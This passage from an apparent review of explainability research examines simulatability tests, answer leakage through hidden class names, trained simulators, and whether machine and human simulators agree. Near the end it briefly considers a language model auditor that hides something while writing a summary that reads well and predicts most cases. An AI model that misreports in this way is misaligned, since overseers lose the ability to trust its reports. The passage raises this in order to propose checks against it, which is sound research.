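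To stop a simulator from solving the task directly, ConSim hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1". The researchers showed that this creates another shortcut. They made a useless explanation whose only concept for each class was the class's name, so the concept for surgeons was "surgeon". This explanation did about as well as no explanation when the real names were visible. When they were hidden, it beat every real method and scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation, because it revealed what each label stood for.

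They recommend including this useless explanation as a control in any test with hidden names. They also suggest using more cases where the classifier is wrong, choosing tasks that simulators can't already solve, and reporting results separately for several simulators. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Today's strongest models might follow explanations more carefully, but they would also be better at solving the task without explanations.

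### Simulators trained for the job

A simulator can also learn to use explanations through training. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a study of this kind that first appeared in 2024. The study compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. In a fact-checking task, for example, a pair might link a phrase in the claim to a phrase in the evidence.

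For each type of explanation, Sun trained a small language model, called an agent, to copy another model's predictions. Explanations that used pairs of phrases helped the agents most in 9 of 12 comparisons. They improved the agents' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, by up to 7.9 points.

Sun's agents also saw the explanations during the test, which Pruthi and colleagues had avoided, so some of the gain could come from highlights that gave away the answer. Sun argues that showing the highlights is safe because they add no information to the text, but the choice of which words to highlight is itself information, as the example with the first and second words shows.

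### Do simulators and people agree?

Sun also cites Pruthi and colleagues for the claim that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies, but their paper doesn't show this. It reports a strong correlation between a machine student's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, which the researchers had degraded by removing highlights. When they tested 30 people, they found no significant differences between types of explanation.

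These are the results for people, alongside those for one of the machine students:

| Highlighted words | Machine student | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 90.6% | 75% |
| Chosen by LIME | 91.3% | 68% |
| Chosen by the model's attention | 93.9% | 69% |

The machine student did best with attention, while people did best with random words. So few people took part that their ranking may be due to chance. The two columns also come from different tests, since people saw a larger share of the model's mistakes than the machine student did. Still, these results don't suggest that the machine's ranking would hold for people.

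Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made a more direct comparison. They showed 28 student volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. As with the horse-race handicappers, their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

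Explanations sometimes misled the volunteers. One volunteer first predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 31 points on average for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The models could answer that they were unable to guess, which counted as a mistake, while people had to choose yes or no.

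In one condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5's score from 48% to 81%, mainly because it answered 91% of the questions instead of 57%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, it would have scored about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. On the same kind of follow-up question, people's scores rose from 46% to 47%.

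The simulator's individual predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. Hong and Roth tested few people, and neither of their simulators is a current model, though a more capable simulator won't necessarily behave more like a person.

### Information that a person cannot use

Pruthi and colleagues' complete list of weights is the clearest case of an explanation that contains everything about a model but is useless to a person. Less extreme explanations can have the same problem. A language model can take in 32 concepts, or several hundred, and refer back to any of them as it answers. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, the students could not look back at the 16 examples they had studied, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. A language model would normally have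 all the same examples in its prompt.

People and language models may also benefit from different wording. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that a plain template sentence quoting the most important evidence helped GPT-5-mini substantially more than a version that a language model had rewritten for fluency. People might prefer the fluent version but learn less from it, or they might find the template too awkward to follow, and only a test with people could show which.

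If the experiment controls for leaked answers, a high gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation carries information about a model, but it doesn't show that a person could use that information. A low gain is harder to interpret because the simulator may have ignored the explanation.

### A language model as the reader

A person may not need to read a large network's parts to understand it if a language model can read them and write a summary. An auditor could ask whether a lending system ever refuses people because of their age, get an answer in a few sentences, and then ask for examples. This would reduce thousands of features to a few familiar ideas that fit in working memory. Mayne and colleagues consider the chance to ask follow-up questions an advantage of explanations in words.

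The auditor would then have to trust that the language model had read the system correctly and left out nothing important. Rudin makes this objection to explaining one black box with another, which leaves two models to troubleshoot. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear reason to misreport, and warn that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A summary from a model that was hiding something could still be easy to read and predict most cases correctly.

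The auditor can check some of this without reading the network. A second language model could be given only the summary and asked to predict the system's decisions in thousands of cases, which would show whether the summary contains the important information. A few people could then do the same for fewer cases, with a comparison group who had no summary. Both tests should include cases where the summary points to a decision the auditor wouldn't have expected, because a model or a person can get the ordinary cases right from prior knowledge.
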